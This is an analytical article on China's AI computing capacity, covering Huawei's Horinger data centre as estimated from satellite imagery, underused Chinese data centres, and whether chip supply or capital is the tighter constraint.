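### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The Horinger campus is in a government-planned development zone that belongs to one of the ten national clusters. Epoch AI studied the campus using satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They inferred which chips each building held from Huawei's estimated chip sales, assuming a four-month delay for delivery.

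One analysis found three AI buildings in operation, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000, because the method depends on several assumptions, including that about 76 percent of the racks are full, the rate reported for the whole development zone.

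| | Horinger, November 2026 | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100s | 81,000 | About 1.1 million | 7% |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |

Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, although New Carlisle draws more power. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for each unit of computing. Even with a subsidy covering half its power bill, Huawei would spend more on electricity than Colossus 2's operator for the same computing, unless its price before the subsidy was also lower.

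Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost so far at $6.4 billion. That is almost exactly $38 billion per IT-GW, so Epoch AI appears to have applied its general price rather than found out what Huawei paid. The real figure may be lower because buildings and land cost less in China. A fourth building should open by the end of 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW.

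Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, a developer using the whole site for 100 days could perform about 1.4 times the computation used to train Grok 3, a frontier model of early 2025. In practice, the site probably serves many users and also runs finished models.

The public record shows help with land and planning for the Huawei site. Clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and satellite images show that villages were cleared for the data centres. The local government has also reported on the fourth building's progress. But neither Huawei nor the government appears to have disclosed any grant, loan or power price for the site.

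Huawei uses its own chips at Horinger, so it could qualify for Inner Mongolia's power discount. Halving the site's electricity bill would save about $50 million a year at the electricity cost in Epoch AI's model, less than 1 percent of what the site cost to build. The state may have provided far more help indirectly, through the Big Fund's investment in the company that makes the chips. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so it would bear much of the loss if customers did not come.

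### Idle data centres

Many other sites have too few customers. In July 2025, four sources told Reuters that data centres built during the boom were running at about 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that local governments had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80 percent of new computing capacity was unused (AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025)).

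China had more than 500 AI computing centres by 2026, and low use was still a problem. Users took up 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 37 percent, according to a government research institute cited in *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). At one site in western China, a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips had equipment in less than a fifth of its racks.

Utilisation percentages measure different things. 观察者网, a Chinese news site, distinguishes five meanings of utilisation: how many racks are full, how many machines are on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a training run, and how much of the capacity earns money. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud reached the common figure of 30 percent by multiplying two averages. Chips were busy about half the time, and when busy delivered about 60 percent of their rated speed. So 30 percent utilisation does not mean that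 70 percent of the chips are switched off. Even well-run clusters fall short of their rated speed, and Berg and Ho assumed 40 percent of it for a large training run.

Still, half the time is a lot for expensive chips to stand idle, and the main cause seems to be how local officials decide what to build. 赛格大道 argues that their superiors judge them on investment, number of racks and theoretical computing power, while companies care whether anyone rents the machines. One county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre. Wang adds that officials change posts every three to five years, so they favour projects that show results before they leave. Construction grants and vouchers also attracted investors who knew little about computing, and some builders counted on the state to become their customer.

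Location and equipment lowered usage further. Many western sites responded too slowly for users in the east, and centres that mixed Nvidia's chips with several Chinese types were hard to combine into one service. By contrast, the leading platforms use 90–95 percent of their capacity.

Beijing responded by restricting construction. In 2025 the NDRC reviewed the whole sector, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March, and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. According to one of Reuters' sources, the NDRC also wanted new projects to have a signed contract for computing time and to meet a minimum level of use. Requiring a contract makes builders show that there is demand before they spend the money.

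The government is also trying to rent out existing computing capacity. Xinhua reports that a national platform now lists more than 2,000 computing products and has over 10,000 business users. This could help companies that need a few hundred chips, but scattered centres with different chips and slow links are of little use for frontier training. Introl describes a test network across 40 cities that is said to reach 98 percent of a single data centre's efficiency, but training for months on mixed hardware is much harder than running a test.

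Local governments have less to spend. RAND finds that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, while the state relies more on investment funds, targeted credit and instructions to companies.

### Money or chips

China has idle computers while its best developers complain of shortages. Liang (2026) explains in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that demand for advanced chips has outrun supply, while older and less capable chips go unused. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost none of the chips in its cloud servers are idle. Building more local data centres of the usual kind would not relieve the shortage of advanced chips.

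Huawei's output is the best evidence that the supply of chips limits AI computing in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together these would equal roughly 690,000 H100s, or three-fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2, a single American site. Even with unlimited money, the Chinese government could not have matched that site using every 910C sold by then.

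赛格大道 estimates that SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, while Chinese demand exceeds 4.2 million. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is even scarcer. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. CFR estimates that importing three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

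Companies also appear able to pay for more chips than they can get at home. ByteDance has invested more than $2.1 billion in data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, and Alibaba and Tencent are expanding elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented (Epoch AI). Training on Chinese hardware is possible, though. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips (Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*).

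There is also an argument that money is what limits AI computing in China. Lee writes in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that Chinese cloud companies earn 90 to 95 percent of their revenue at home, where a price war keeps returns low. In the second quarter of 2026 Alibaba's capital spending rose 75 percent while its profit fell 75 percent, and it then sold $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for AI. Moody's warns that several Chinese companies could spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027.

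Lee also points to InnoLight, a Chinese maker of optical parts for data centres. Its overseas revenue tripled in the first half of 2026, while its mainland revenue rose by only 8 percent. This is consistent with weak demand in China, but a chip shortage would also have reduced orders for the parts that connect chips.

If Alibaba, a leading Chinese company, were free to buy the chips, building one site like Colossus 2 would still severely strain its finances. The site would cost about $36 billion at Epoch AI's price. Alibaba invested $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the site would take roughly eleven months of spending at that rate, and Alibaba also has to serve its existing customers. Large cash reserves and state banks could help, but building several such sites and replacing their chips every few years would be much harder.

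Chip supply seems to limit AI computing in China more than money does for now, though money would probably become the main limit if the United States allowed large chip exports. Most forms of state support do little to increase chip supply. Vouchers, cheap power and new data centres raise demand for Chinese chips that are already scarce, though the extra orders may encourage manufacturers to expand. The Big Fund invests in supply directly, but new factories take years to build, and money alone cannot buy the advanced chipmaking machines that foreign governments keep from China.
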